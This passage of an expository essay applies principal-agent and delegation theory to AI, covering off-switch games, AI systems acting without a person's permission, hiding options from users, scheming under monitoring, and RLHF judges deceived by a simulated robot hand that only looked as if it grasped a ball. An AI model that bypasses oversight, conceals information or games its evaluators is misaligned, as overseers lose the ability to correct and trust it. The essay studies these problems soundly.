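The switch comes at a bias of about 0.289, where *b*² equals 1/12. Advice becomes worthless at 0.25, so between those two figures she should hand her savings to a man whose word she cannot use at all. In fact, asking for advice is never her best option in this example. If he divides the scale into *N* intervals, her average loss is

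1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

and for two or more intervals the second term alone is at least *b*². By keeping the decision, she can correct for his bias on average, but he then has to be vague, and the vagueness costs her more than the bias would have.

Dessein concludes that, in general, a principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. Suppose the investor already knows that *s* lies within a range 0.4 wide. Her expected loss from deciding alone is then only 0.4²/12, or about 0.013, so she should keep the decision even when the bias is 0.12.

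He also found that the principal should sometimes give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.3 and a colleague's is 0.15. Their biases differ by only 0.15, so the adviser can credibly tell his colleague whether *s* is above or below 0.2. If the colleague decides, the investor loses about 0.066, less than if she decided alone or let the adviser decide. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser who faces a veto may propose whatever she will accept, which again distorts his advice somewhat.

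### Freedom up to a limit

The investor can also let the adviser decide but forbid some choices. Holmström (1984), in *On the Theory of Delegation*, studied arrangements in which the principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks one. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit him with proving that an unbroken range of decisions is the best set to permit under the assumptions of the investor's example.

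An adviser who always wants to invest too much needs a cap rather than a floor, which would only push him higher when *s* is low. Suppose his bias is 0.12 and she sets the cap at 0.88. The cap doesn't affect him when *s* is below 0.76, because he then wants to invest less than 0.88. When *s* is 0.88, the cap makes him choose the right proportion. When *s* is 1, he invests 0.12 too little instead of 0.12 too much. So this cap never leaves her worse off, and it usually helps when it binds.

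A lower cap would sometimes hurt her, so she has to find the best balance. Moving the cap changes the outcome only when the adviser would like to exceed it, so the cap should equal the average value of *s* in those cases. If the cap is *c*, he would like to exceed it whenever *s* is above *c* − *b*, and the average of *s* between *c* − *b* and 1 is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives

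*c* = 1 − *b*,

and her average loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. The table compares it with her other options.

| Adviser's bias | Decide alone | Ask for advice | Delegate freely | Delegate with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, the investor should therefore delegate the decision but cap what the adviser can choose. Even a ban on borrowing, which is a cap at 1, would cut her loss to 0.072 and make delegation worthwhile. Delegation stops being useful only when the bias reaches 0.5. The best cap is then 0.5, and the adviser always chooses it because he never wants less.

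*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) lists company organisation, monopoly regulation and trade agreements among the uses of such models. The price cap that Amador and Bagwell recommended for a regulator who cannot pay subsidies follows the same logic, because a monopoly always wants a higher price than the regulator does. A principal who does not know how biased the agent is could offer several sets of limits and let the agent choose one. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that a single cap for every agent is still best if the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors hurt her much more than small ones.

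To set the best cap, the investor also needs to know how likely each value of *s* is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows nothing about these probabilities and wants to minimize her worst possible loss. If she must use a fixed set of permitted choices, it is optimal to give the agent full freedom when the bias is at most 0.5 and to fix the decision herself when it is larger.

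She can do better by choosing the limits at random. Suppose the bias is 0.5. With probability 1/3 she fixes the investment at 0.25, and otherwise she lets the adviser choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The first rule does badly when *s* is high and the second when *s* is low, so mixing them cuts the average loss at the worst value of *s* from 0.25 to about 0.19. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the best rule cuts it to about 0.17. That rule always permits a default investment of about 0.41 and always forbids anything between that and 0.59. It usually also permits a range above 0.59, whose ends she draws at random. When *s* is 0, the adviser wants 0.5, and he chooses the default because nothing in the higher range is closer to 0.5.

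### Leaving the agent a reason to investigate

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows the facts from the start. Often someone first has to find them out, and who does so may depend on who will decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over their board but often lack the information to use it.

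In one model, a company's headquarters and a division manager look for a project to carry out. Several projects seem alike at first, and some would be disastrous. Each side can investigate, which takes effort and may turn up nothing. If headquarters learns what the projects would yield, it picks its own favourite. If only the manager learns this, headquarters accepts his proposal, because his favourite is usually good for the company too and a random pick could be a disaster. The manager then has real authority, although headquarters could legally overrule him.

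Let *E* be the chance that headquarters becomes informed and *e* the chance that the manager does. Headquarters earns *B* from its own favourite project and, on average, a fraction α of that from the manager's favourite. Before the cost of its investigation, its average profit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The manager gets his own favourite only if headquarters is uninformed, so the more headquarters investigates, the less reason the manager has to investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 100 and α is 0.8. The manager becomes informed 90 per cent of the time if headquarters never investigates, but only 45 per cent of the time if headquarters becomes informed half the time. Headquarters earns 72 on average if it never investigates and 68 if it does, even if its research is free. If the manager still became informed 90 per cent of the time, investigating would raise headquarters'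 profit to 86.

Being informed every time would be better still, but Aghion and Tirole assume that certainty takes too much effort to attain. The harder problem for headquarters is keeping its promise to stay out, because once the manager has done his work, it would like to check whether a better project exists. One solution is to give him the formal right to decide, so that nobody can overrule him. Another is to give each superior so many subordinates that she has no time to look closely at any of them. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded. Urgent decisions and divided ownership also make interference harder.

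In the drilling example, watching the driller made him work because the landowner knew what careful work looked like and could pay for it. When a manager looks for projects, nobody knows beforehand which one is right, and headquarters' own investigation replaces the manager's work instead of measuring it. Headquarters should therefore keep the decisions it already understands well, since these require little initiative from the manager.

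Formal authority also affects how much the two sides tell each other. Suppose the manager has information that would make it easier for headquarters to investigate projects. If he has a 45 per cent chance of finding his favourite project, and the project headquarters would choose gives him only 30 per cent as much benefit, he is better off withholding the information. If nobody could overrule him, he would gain by sharing it, because headquarters could then help him when his own search failed. So an agent may hide more from a principal who keeps the right to decide.

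Limits on delegation can also encourage research. An agent who has learned nothing will usually choose something in the middle. Ball and Gao show that a principal may want to forbid choices near the middle, so that the agent is worse off if he stays ignorant and has more reason to find out the facts. Under some conditions on how much effort research takes, she even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. If a biased agent learns nothing, the choice he prefers differs from the one she would prefer, so forbidding choices near his hurts her less.

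### Alignment, accuracy and reach

A principal may be uncertain about an AI system's goals and how good its judgement is. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) that whether to delegate depends on the agent's alignment (how closely its values match the principal's), accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and reach (which problems and options it can access).

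In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and receive the amount inside, or leave it closed and receive nothing. If she decides herself, she will always open it, because its average value is 2. She could also let Bob decide, after he looks into another box that shows him one of the two amounts her box does not contain. However, Bob values opening Alice's box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she does not know which.

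If Bob values opening the box 4 more than Alice does, he always opens it, so his information changes nothing and she gets 2 on average. If he values it 3 less, he opens it only when he knows that it does not contain −5. She avoids the loss, but he also leaves many good boxes closed, so she gets about 1.83. Overall, she would get about 1.92 by delegating, slightly less than by deciding herself. If Bob had the same information but shared her values, she would get about 2.33.

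How much misalignment Alice can accept depends on the problem. If Bob valued opening this box only 0.9 more than she does, he would make the same choice as a perfectly aligned Bob in every case, and she should delegate. But if the box were certain to contain −0.5, the same Bob would open it and she would lose 0.5. Any fixed preference for opening boxes, however small, would harm her in some possible decision.

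Herrmann and colleagues prove a general condition that must hold if a principal would hand over every possible decision to an agent. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and values, and then preferred one option to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. When the two are known to have the same values, this becomes a requirement about beliefs, which they take from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and colleagues. Whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount herself.

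The requirement is much weaker for a single class of decisions. Suppose Alice thinks rain is as likely as not, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. Bob wants what she wants, but his estimates are far too cautious. He puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent when rain is certain and at 40 per cent when it is certain not to rain. At prices below 0.4 or above 0.6, he does what she would have done. Between those prices, he buys only when it is going to rain. So whatever the price, she should let him decide rather than decide without his information. But if she heard him say 60 per cent, she would know that rain was certain and would pay 0.9 for the ticket, while he would refuse.

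An agent's reach, meaning the options available to it, can matter more than its alignment or accuracy. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can get only three kinds of box, while he can get those and two better ones. If each available kind is equally likely to come up, she earns about 0.67 on average, while he would earn 1.9 for her. Even if he charged her a fee of 1, which would create a conflict of interest, she would still gain by delegating. Greater reach can also make delegation more dangerous, because the extra options may include worse ones. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as an option that an AI might have and a person would not.

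The proof assumes that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough. Herrmann and colleagues concede that AI systems built on neural networks rarely behave this way. They argue that broad delegation, already demanding with a rational agent whose choices are easy to interpret, will be harder with an opaque one. The case for delegating a particular class of decisions depends more on facts about the agent. Alice needs at least a rough idea of how far Bob's preferences differ from hers and of which boxes he will find. She could learn both by testing him many times, but only when his mistakes do little harm.

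### Limiting what a possibly misaligned AI can learn

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned or is trying to do as much harm as it can. Suppose the designer is a hospital that could let an AI choose which patients get a treatment. The hospital gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps and loses 1 for each one it harms. The hospital knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not which patients.

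As a safeguard, the hospital can set how many patients in each group the AI treats, which is easier to check than whether each choice was right. It can also limit the patient data that the AI sees. More detailed data help an aligned AI find the patients who will benefit, but they also help a misaligned AI find those whom the treatment will harm.

Among 18 young adults, the treatment would help 8 and harm 10. Without the AI, the hospital's best choice is to treat nobody, which scores 0. If the hospital gives the AI unlimited data and has it treat 8 patients, an aligned AI scores 8 and a misaligned one scores −8.

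Now suppose the hospital releases only data that cannot single out the patients most likely to come to harm. The treatment would then help at least a third of any set of patients the AI picks, though the data may still reveal some patients who are certain to benefit. The hospital has the AI treat only 3 patients. An aligned AI can then score 3 at best. A misaligned AI must include at least one patient who benefits, so its score cannot fall below −1.

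The hospital's ranking of these plans depends on how much weight it gives the worst case. With a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best, the unlimited-data plan scores −2, ignoring the AI scores 0, and the limited-data plan scores 0.5. Fudenberg and Liang show that the limited-data plan is the best possible for a hospital with these weights.

The risk-reward frontier contains every combination of best-case and worst-case results in which the designer cannot improve one without worsening the other. With unlimited data, the frontier is a straight line along which each point added to the best case lowers the worst case by a point. Treating 4 patients instead of 8, for example, changes the two scores from 8 and −8 to 4 and −4. Limiting the number of treatments therefore reduces the hospital's exposure to the AI but does not improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Limiting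 the data does improve it, since the hospital risks 1 point to gain 3.

The limit helps only if it makes it harder to identify the patients who would be harmed. Suppose the hospital instead limited the data so that it could reveal who was certain to be harmed but could not identify any group of patients in which more than two-thirds would benefit. To be most useful, the AI would then have to treat 12 patients. An aligned AI would help 8 of them and harm 4, while a misaligned one would help 4 and harm 8. The scores are 4 and −4, so the terms are no better than with unlimited data.

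The best limits are asymmetric because the hospital would treat nobody in this group without the AI. The AI is useful only for finding the exceptions, so the data should identify them as clearly as possible. A misaligned AI could use the same data to avoid those patients, but the limit ensures that at least a third of any others it picks would still benefit. In a group where the treatment usually helps, the hospital would treat everyone by default, so the best limits are reversed. The AI should be free to identify patients who should be spared the treatment, while the hospital limits how clearly the data can show who will benefit.

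When the treatment helps a share *p* of a group and *p* is below one half, the data should ensure that it helps at least a share

1 − √((1 − *p*)/2η)

of any patients the AI picks out, where η is the weight on the worst case. For the young adults *p* is 4/9, and a weight of 5/8 gives the limit of one third. If the weight is below about 0.28, the hospital should not limit the data at all. If it is 0.9 or more, the hospital should ignore the AI.

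Fudenberg and Liang's example has two more age groups, and the hospital should stop relying on the AI at a different point for each.

| Age group | Share the treatment helps | Ignore the AI if the weight on the worst case is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 |

The hospital should rely on the AI longest where the treatment is about as likely to help as to harm. The treatment helps only one in ten of the oldest patients, so limiting the data cannot guarantee that more than a tenth of the patients the AI picks from this group will benefit. The hospital therefore has little protection against a misaligned AI when treating these patients.

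In Holmström's model of hidden action, extra information never hurts a principal who receives it and can commit to using it well. In the delegation model discussed here, however, giving the agent extra information can hurt the principal. A hospital that puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case would lose by giving the AI unlimited data, even if the data were free and perfectly accurate. The hospital makes delegation safer by keeping the AI less informed, without learning more about the patients or the AI.

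This safeguard works only if the hospital knows how much the data can reveal. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can limit the AI's inputs however it likes, but a capable AI might infer more from a scan or a doctor's notes than the hospital expects. They also assume that the AI is either completely aligned or completely hostile, and that the hospital decides only once. They suggest that a hospital able to watch the results over time might let the AI treat a few patients early on to learn whether it is aligned, at some risk to those patients.

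## Whether unequal information is enough to cause misalignment

In most of the examples so far, the agent both knew more than the principal and wanted something different, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the information alone. According to LaCroix, a value alignment problem can arise when someone delegates a task to an AI system and either their objectives or their information differ. Rauba and colleagues think the problem requires both differences. In their view, an AI that fully shares its principal's goals will report truthfully, so its private information does no harm by itself.

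If Rauba and colleagues are right, developers can safely let an AI know things that they do not, as long as they get its goals right, but LaCroix's view implies that such an AI could still be misaligned.

### Three axes and four combinations

LaCroix describes misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis measures how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal wants. The information axis measures how far the principal can observe, understand and check what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose interests count, since a system's developers, its users and the people it affects may want different things.

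His main example is predictive policing, in which police use software to predict where crime will happen. Nobody can observe future crimes, so developers train the software on past arrests. Arrests depend partly on where officers have patrolled, so the software sends more officers to areas they already patrol heavily. The extra arrests they make there go into the training data for the next version. Using arrest records as the measure of crime is a fault on the objectives axis. It also hides the bias from people who rely on the predictions, and the residents most affected have the least chance to correct it.

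LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal because progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. He expects alignment to become harder as AI systems grow more general, spread into more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was easier to align because it had a narrow target and an objective that developers could state precisely.

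LaCroix argues that conflicting incentives are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem between humans. A principal who knew everything the agent knows could write a contract that made the agent serve her despite the conflict, and an agent who wants what she wants may still do the wrong thing if the two have different information. He thinks AI differs in that a badly specified objective can be enough to cause the problem.

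Rauba and colleagues argue that scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's, is a rational response when the AI has such goals, knows things its principal does not and is aware of being monitored. Scheming can involve hidden action, when the AI already works against its principal in secret, or hidden information, when it conceals its goals until people trust it with more freedom. An AI that shared its principal's goals would have no reason to hide its actions or its goals.

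The two accounts can be tested against the four possible combinations of goals and information.

| Goals | Information | What the principal can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Equal | The first best |
| Conflicting | Equal | The first best, if she can enforce a contract |
| Shared | Unequal | Often less than the first best, unless the two can pool what they know |
| Conflicting | Unequal | Usually less than the first best |

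### When the goals conflict

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, calls the incentive problem "trivial" if the head of an organisation has complete information, because the head can pay employees only for making the correct decision. This requires knowing both what each employee did and what each should have done, which Groves considers unreasonable to expect in a complex organisation.

The employees must also be able to count on the payment. The power plant and the coal mine had equal information but still lost value, because no court could verify the special boiler. LaCroix's account can cover this case because he counts non-verifiability as a kind of information asymmetry, but here the court lacks information, not the principal. If an information asymmetry means that one party knows something the other does not, conflicting interests can be enough to cause a loss even between two people,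 as long as nobody can enforce the terms they need.

A developer can control an AI system without a court if she can retrain it or switch it off. Without powers like these, knowing exactly what the system is doing will not help her, as the recommender example showed.

When goals conflict and information is unequal, the principal usually loses something. The landowner lost nothing, however, when she could sell the water to a driller who had savings and did not mind risk. Groves discusses profit-sharing, which gives each employee a fixed salary and a share of the organisation's total payoff. Employees then gain from whatever benefits the organisation, and the head does not need to know what each of them did. He also designed pay rules that lead self-interested managers of separate divisions to report truthfully and make the best decisions for the whole organisation. The combination that worries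 Rauba and colleagues therefore does not make a loss certain, provided that the agent responds to payment.

### A team whose members know different things

Economists have a separate theory for people who want the same thing but know different things. Jacob Marschak introduced it in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and later developed it with Roy Radner. In this theory, a team is a group of decision-makers who have "common interests and beliefs" (Radner 2018) but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Economists use the theory to work out who should decide what, who should know what, and which rule each member should follow given what they know.

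In an example with invented numbers, a restaurant owner sends her assistant to the market, where he can buy an extra crate of fish. The crate is worth 100 to the restaurant if a large party has booked for that evening and 20 otherwise. It costs 40 on a cheap day and 80 on an expensive one. The chance of a booking is 50%, as is the chance of a cheap day. Only the owner knows whether a party has booked, and only the assistant sees the price.

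The crate is worth 60 on average, so the assistant should buy it on cheap days, when the restaurant gains 20 on average, and not on expensive ones. This rule earns the restaurant 10 a day on average. If he could phone the owner, he would buy whenever there was a booking, and the average would rise to 20.

The assistant wants exactly what the owner wants, but one day in four he buys a crate she does not need, and one day in four he fails to buy one she does need. The agency loss is 10. LaCroix is therefore right that unequal information can produce unwanted results without a conflict of interest. But the assistant follows the rule the owner would have given him, so no bonus or penalty could improve his choices. The only remedy is to share information, which is worthwhile if a phone call costs less than 10.

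Rauba and colleagues say that unequal information is harmless when goals are shared and reports are truthful, but a truthful report can still leave out something that matters. They also argue that full reporting would create a lot of work for a supervisor, who would have to go through every document an AI retrieved, every tool it used and every step of its reasoning. Even a well-meaning AI would therefore leave its principal partly uninformed.

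### Why an AI might let a person switch it off

Almost any goal can give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

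Suppose the robot is about to book her a holiday. It thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the holiday is worth 10 to her and a 25 per cent chance that it would leave her 20 worse off. Booking without asking is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 to her on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, she approves the booking only if she wants the holiday, so waiting is worth 7.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always makes the right choice for herself. If *U* is the value of the plan to her, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

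min{Pr(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], Pr(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]}.

The left-hand term is the value the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the right-hand term is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. For the holiday, these are 7.5 and 5, so waiting is better by 5, the smaller of the two.

The robot gains by waiting because the human's decision depends on something the robot does not know. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.25, and the robot would do better to book the holiday straight away. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

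The robot's uncertainty makes it more tolerant of human error. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, whether or not she would like the holiday. A robot that was certain she would like it would get 10 by booking it and only 8 by asking, so it would book without asking. The uncertain robot still expects 5 from asking, twice the 2.5 it expects from booking without asking. It would stop asking only if she was wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

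*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, an AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will defer too readily to be of much use.

In this game, the principal is better informed than the robot, because she knows what the holiday is worth to her and the robot knows nothing relevant that she does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew her preferences perfectly might need an off switch, because it could lack a fact about the world that she knows and choose a disastrous action without realising it. LaCroix has this kind of case in mind, where the principal and the robot have no conflict over goals.

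### When each side knows something the other does not

An AI that has read the code or searched the files often knows things its user does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies whether an AI will let a human switch it off when each has private information.

In the File Deletion Game, a human asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI obtains code for the job, either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives their shared payoff if the code runs. If it does not run, the payoff is 0.

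| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the AI always waits for permission. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

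Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking but asks before running modern code. Running legacy code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. When the AI asks about modern code, the human refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash and gives a payoff of 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which gives 5. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

This is the best the two can do without talking to each other, so an AI with exactly the human's goals will bypass her half the time, because she would make a mistake if it asked. A human on version 1.0 who did not know the type of code would refuse legacy code worth 3 to her. If they could pool their information, they would run the code only when it matched the system, and the average payoff would be 2.

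Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always wait without making either side worse off if its observations are redundant, meaning that they reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the human's observations already show. The original off-switch game is one example. If the human's observations are the redundant ones, the AI never needs to wait. Both results hold even if neither side knows the whole situation, as long as one side knows everything useful that the other does.

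A better-informed human does not necessarily receive more deference. In a second version of the game, the human's system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait. She refuses on versions 1.0 and 1.1, which look the same to her, and agrees on 2.0, so the average payoff is 1. Running type A code without asking would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

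If she can see the full number, the AI should run type A code without asking and wait only for type B. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI always waited. On version 1.1, a human who did not know the type of code would now agree to run it, because it is worth 0.5 on average. Type A code would therefore lose 2 there whether or not the AI asked, while acting without asking adds the gain of 1 on version 1.0. Better information helps the human here, but it also makes the AI consult her less.

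Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the AI one more message to choose from changes its best behaviour from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. If the AI can send everything it has observed, however, it can always wait without lowering the payoff. In the File Deletion Game, for example, an AI that could say "legacy" or "modern" could always wait, and it and the human would get the full payoff of 2.

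In these games, asking also carries no penalty, the human is rational, and the human and the AI interact only once. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

### Hiding things from someone for her own good

An AI that shares a person's goals may also have reason to limit what that person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world but give the human more information.

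In one example, a human wants to install CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics chip. She asks her computer for a list of available versions. Only the AI knows which ones work with her other software, and it can remove versions from the list but cannot send her a message. Suppose four versions are available and only one works. She picks the working version a quarter of the time from the full list, and every time if the AI hides the other three.

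If she doesn't know why versions are missing, she learns less about what is available from the short list than from the full one. But if she knows that the AI removes exactly the versions that would not work, she can work out from the short list which ones will. Emmons and colleagues proved that an AI with the human's goals sometimes has to take actions that interfere with her observations, but never needs an overall policy that interferes with them. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world.

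The proof assumes that the human responds as well as possible to the AI's policy. If she does not, an AI may have other reasons to interfere. In another example, a human is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. She cares a great deal whether a computer is designed for graphics chips and only slightly about the brand of processor. The AI will have to choose a computer for her later and does not know which design she prefers. It can find out by making one computer look like a graphics machine and seeing which she picks. The false description may lead her to a slightly worse choice now, but it prevents a worse one later. The AI would not need to mislead her if she could state her preference.

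People may also choose better with less information. Suppose a human must pick one of two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. With the parameter they use, the human gets about 3.86 on average from the manual and 3.93 from the summary. With the manual, she makes fewer mistakes when the better setting is worth 7 but more when it is worth 1, and the extra mistakes lower her average more than the avoided ones raise it.

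Hiding information does not always help, even when the AI has the right goals. Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which a human chose among five products after an AI had hidden some of them. When the AI had no private information, each extra product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products was more useful when the AI had more private information, but hiding too many kept the human from using what she knew. Leaving her a single option was best only when she chose almost at random.

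They also proved that an AI never needs to interfere in this way if it can tell the human everything it knows, in a form she understands, without either of them spending time or effort. They doubt that this is usually possible, because reading takes time, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other.

### Whether these cases are misalignment

When the AI in the File Deletion Game runs legacy code on version 2.0, the human loses 1, and she would have refused to let it run the code if she had known everything. But the AI was pursuing her goals and chose the policy that she would have chosen for it. It is therefore misleading to call the AI misaligned because of one bad result, even though a definition based on visible breakdowns would count this case as misalignment.

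Shared goals also limit how much the human can lose. The AI can always wait, which gives her the same average payoff of 1 as making every decision herself. If its beliefs about the odds are accurate, it will act without asking only when this raises her average. Unequal information by itself therefore makes her lose part of what the two could gain by pooling their knowledge. But an agent with conflicting goals can leave the principal worse off than if she had never used it, as the misaligned AI in the hospital could.

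LaCroix's disagreement with Rauba and colleagues is also partly about words. LaCroix places inner alignment on the information axis. Inner alignment is the problem of whether a system has learned the goal that its developers rewarded, and the agent that went to the coin's old position is an example. LaCroix could treat this as a failure of information, since the developers could not see what the agent had learned. But an agent that tends to go where its developers don't want it to go has a conflict of interest with them, which is what Rauba and colleagues require. So some cases that seem to show unequal information alone causing misalignment also involve conflicting goals.

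The restaurant and the File Deletion Game are better evidence for LaCroix's view, because the goals in them really are identical. They show that unequal information is enough to cause bad results, but not that it is enough to make an agent serve ends the principal did not intend.

### If the goals are only nearly the same

No developer can be sure that an AI's goals match a person's exactly. Suppose the robot that books holidays cares about the human but also earns a commission *d* on each booking. Booking without asking is then worth 2.5 + *d* to the robot, and waiting is worth 7.5 + 0.75*d*, so it still asks as long as *d* is at most 20. More generally, if the human always chooses correctly, the robot will ask whenever its commission is smaller than the average harm in the cases where she would refuse. A small conflict of interest therefore doesn't change the robot's behavior when the possible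 harm is large. If the wrong holiday harmed her by only 1, a commission of 2 would make the robot stop asking, but she would then lose only 0.25 on average.

A payoff that leaves out something the human cares about can be more damaging, and Garber and colleagues point out that the shared payoff in their game may do this. Suppose she dislikes it when the AI runs code without asking, and each time is as bad for her as losing 2. The AI's best policy runs code without asking half the time, so the policy's real value to her is 1.75 − 1 = 0.75, less than the 1 she would get if the AI always waited. An AI that counts only the payoffs in the table would still bypass her.

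If the AI knew nothing useful that the human did not, it could gain nothing by acting without her permission, and leaving her dislike of this out of the payoff would do little harm. Because it does have private information, this small error in its goals leads it to do something she objects to. The information and the goals cause the problem together here, as Rauba and colleagues say, even though the difference in goals is slight and unintended.

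A small conflict can also make communication, the usual remedy for unequal information, less effective. An adviser who shared the investor's goal could tell her exactly how much to invest, but one with a bias of only 0.01 has to be vague. Her average loss from this vagueness is about 0.0033, some 33 times what she would lose if she let him choose for her. The effect depends on the decision. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that slightly enjoyed running code would still say truthfully whether the code was legacy or modern, because a lie would lead the human to run it on the wrong system.

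A person who sees a short list of versions may not be able to tell whether the AI removed those that would not work or those that a favoured supplier did not make. She also cannot assume that an AI hiding options has bad intentions, since a well-meaning AI may hide them too. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to disclose when they interfere with what users see and to let users override this. The disclosure would be most useful if it came from software that the AI could not alter, like the time stamps on the teachers' photographs, because an AI with a reason to hide a version also has a reason not to disclose that it did.

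## Training AI on the judgements of people who see only part of its work

In the File Deletion Game, the AI had the human's goals from the start. Developers of real systems have to instil those goals, often by training the AI on people's judgements of its work. If the judges see only part of that work, the training can itself create a conflict of interest, because the AI learns to produce whatever looks good to them.

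### How choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. First, an AI does the same task in two ways and a person, the judge, picks the better result. Second, developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any result, to give higher scores to the results the judge prefers. Third, the AI generates many responses, and developers train it to produce high-scoring ones more often.

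To turn choices into scores, researchers usually assume that people choose more reliably when the difference between two results is large. If the results are worth *G*₁ and *G*₂ to the judge, she picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*G*₁ − *G*₂))),

where β measures how consistent she is. With β = 1, she picks a result worth 2 more than the other 88 per cent of the time, and she picks each of two equally good results half the time. Developers can therefore work backwards from how often she picks a result to how much better she thinks it is. With unlimited comparisons, this recovers the value of every result except for a constant added to all of them, which does not affect which behaviour is best.

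Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this guarantee assumes the judge sees everything that matters. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer does not see the web pages the system read. Evaluators may also lack the time or capacity to assess every step of an AI agent's long task, as *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it.

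The reward model adds errors of its own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a reward model gives a score to any string of text, including nonsense, so an AI trained too hard may write nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows as the AI's output drifts from what it wrote before this training. The penalty keeps the output close to text that the reward model can score sensibly, but it does not correct the judges' mistakes. If they liked a wrong answer because it looked convincing, even a reward model that matched their judgements perfectly would give it a high score.

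### When hiding a failure pays

Lang and colleagues model an AI that sees everything that happens and a judge who sees only some of it, such as a log. From what she sees, the judge forms a belief about what happened, and she values the log at the average value of the possibilities. If *s* is what really happened and *o* is what she saw, its apparent value is

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) × *G*(*s*′),

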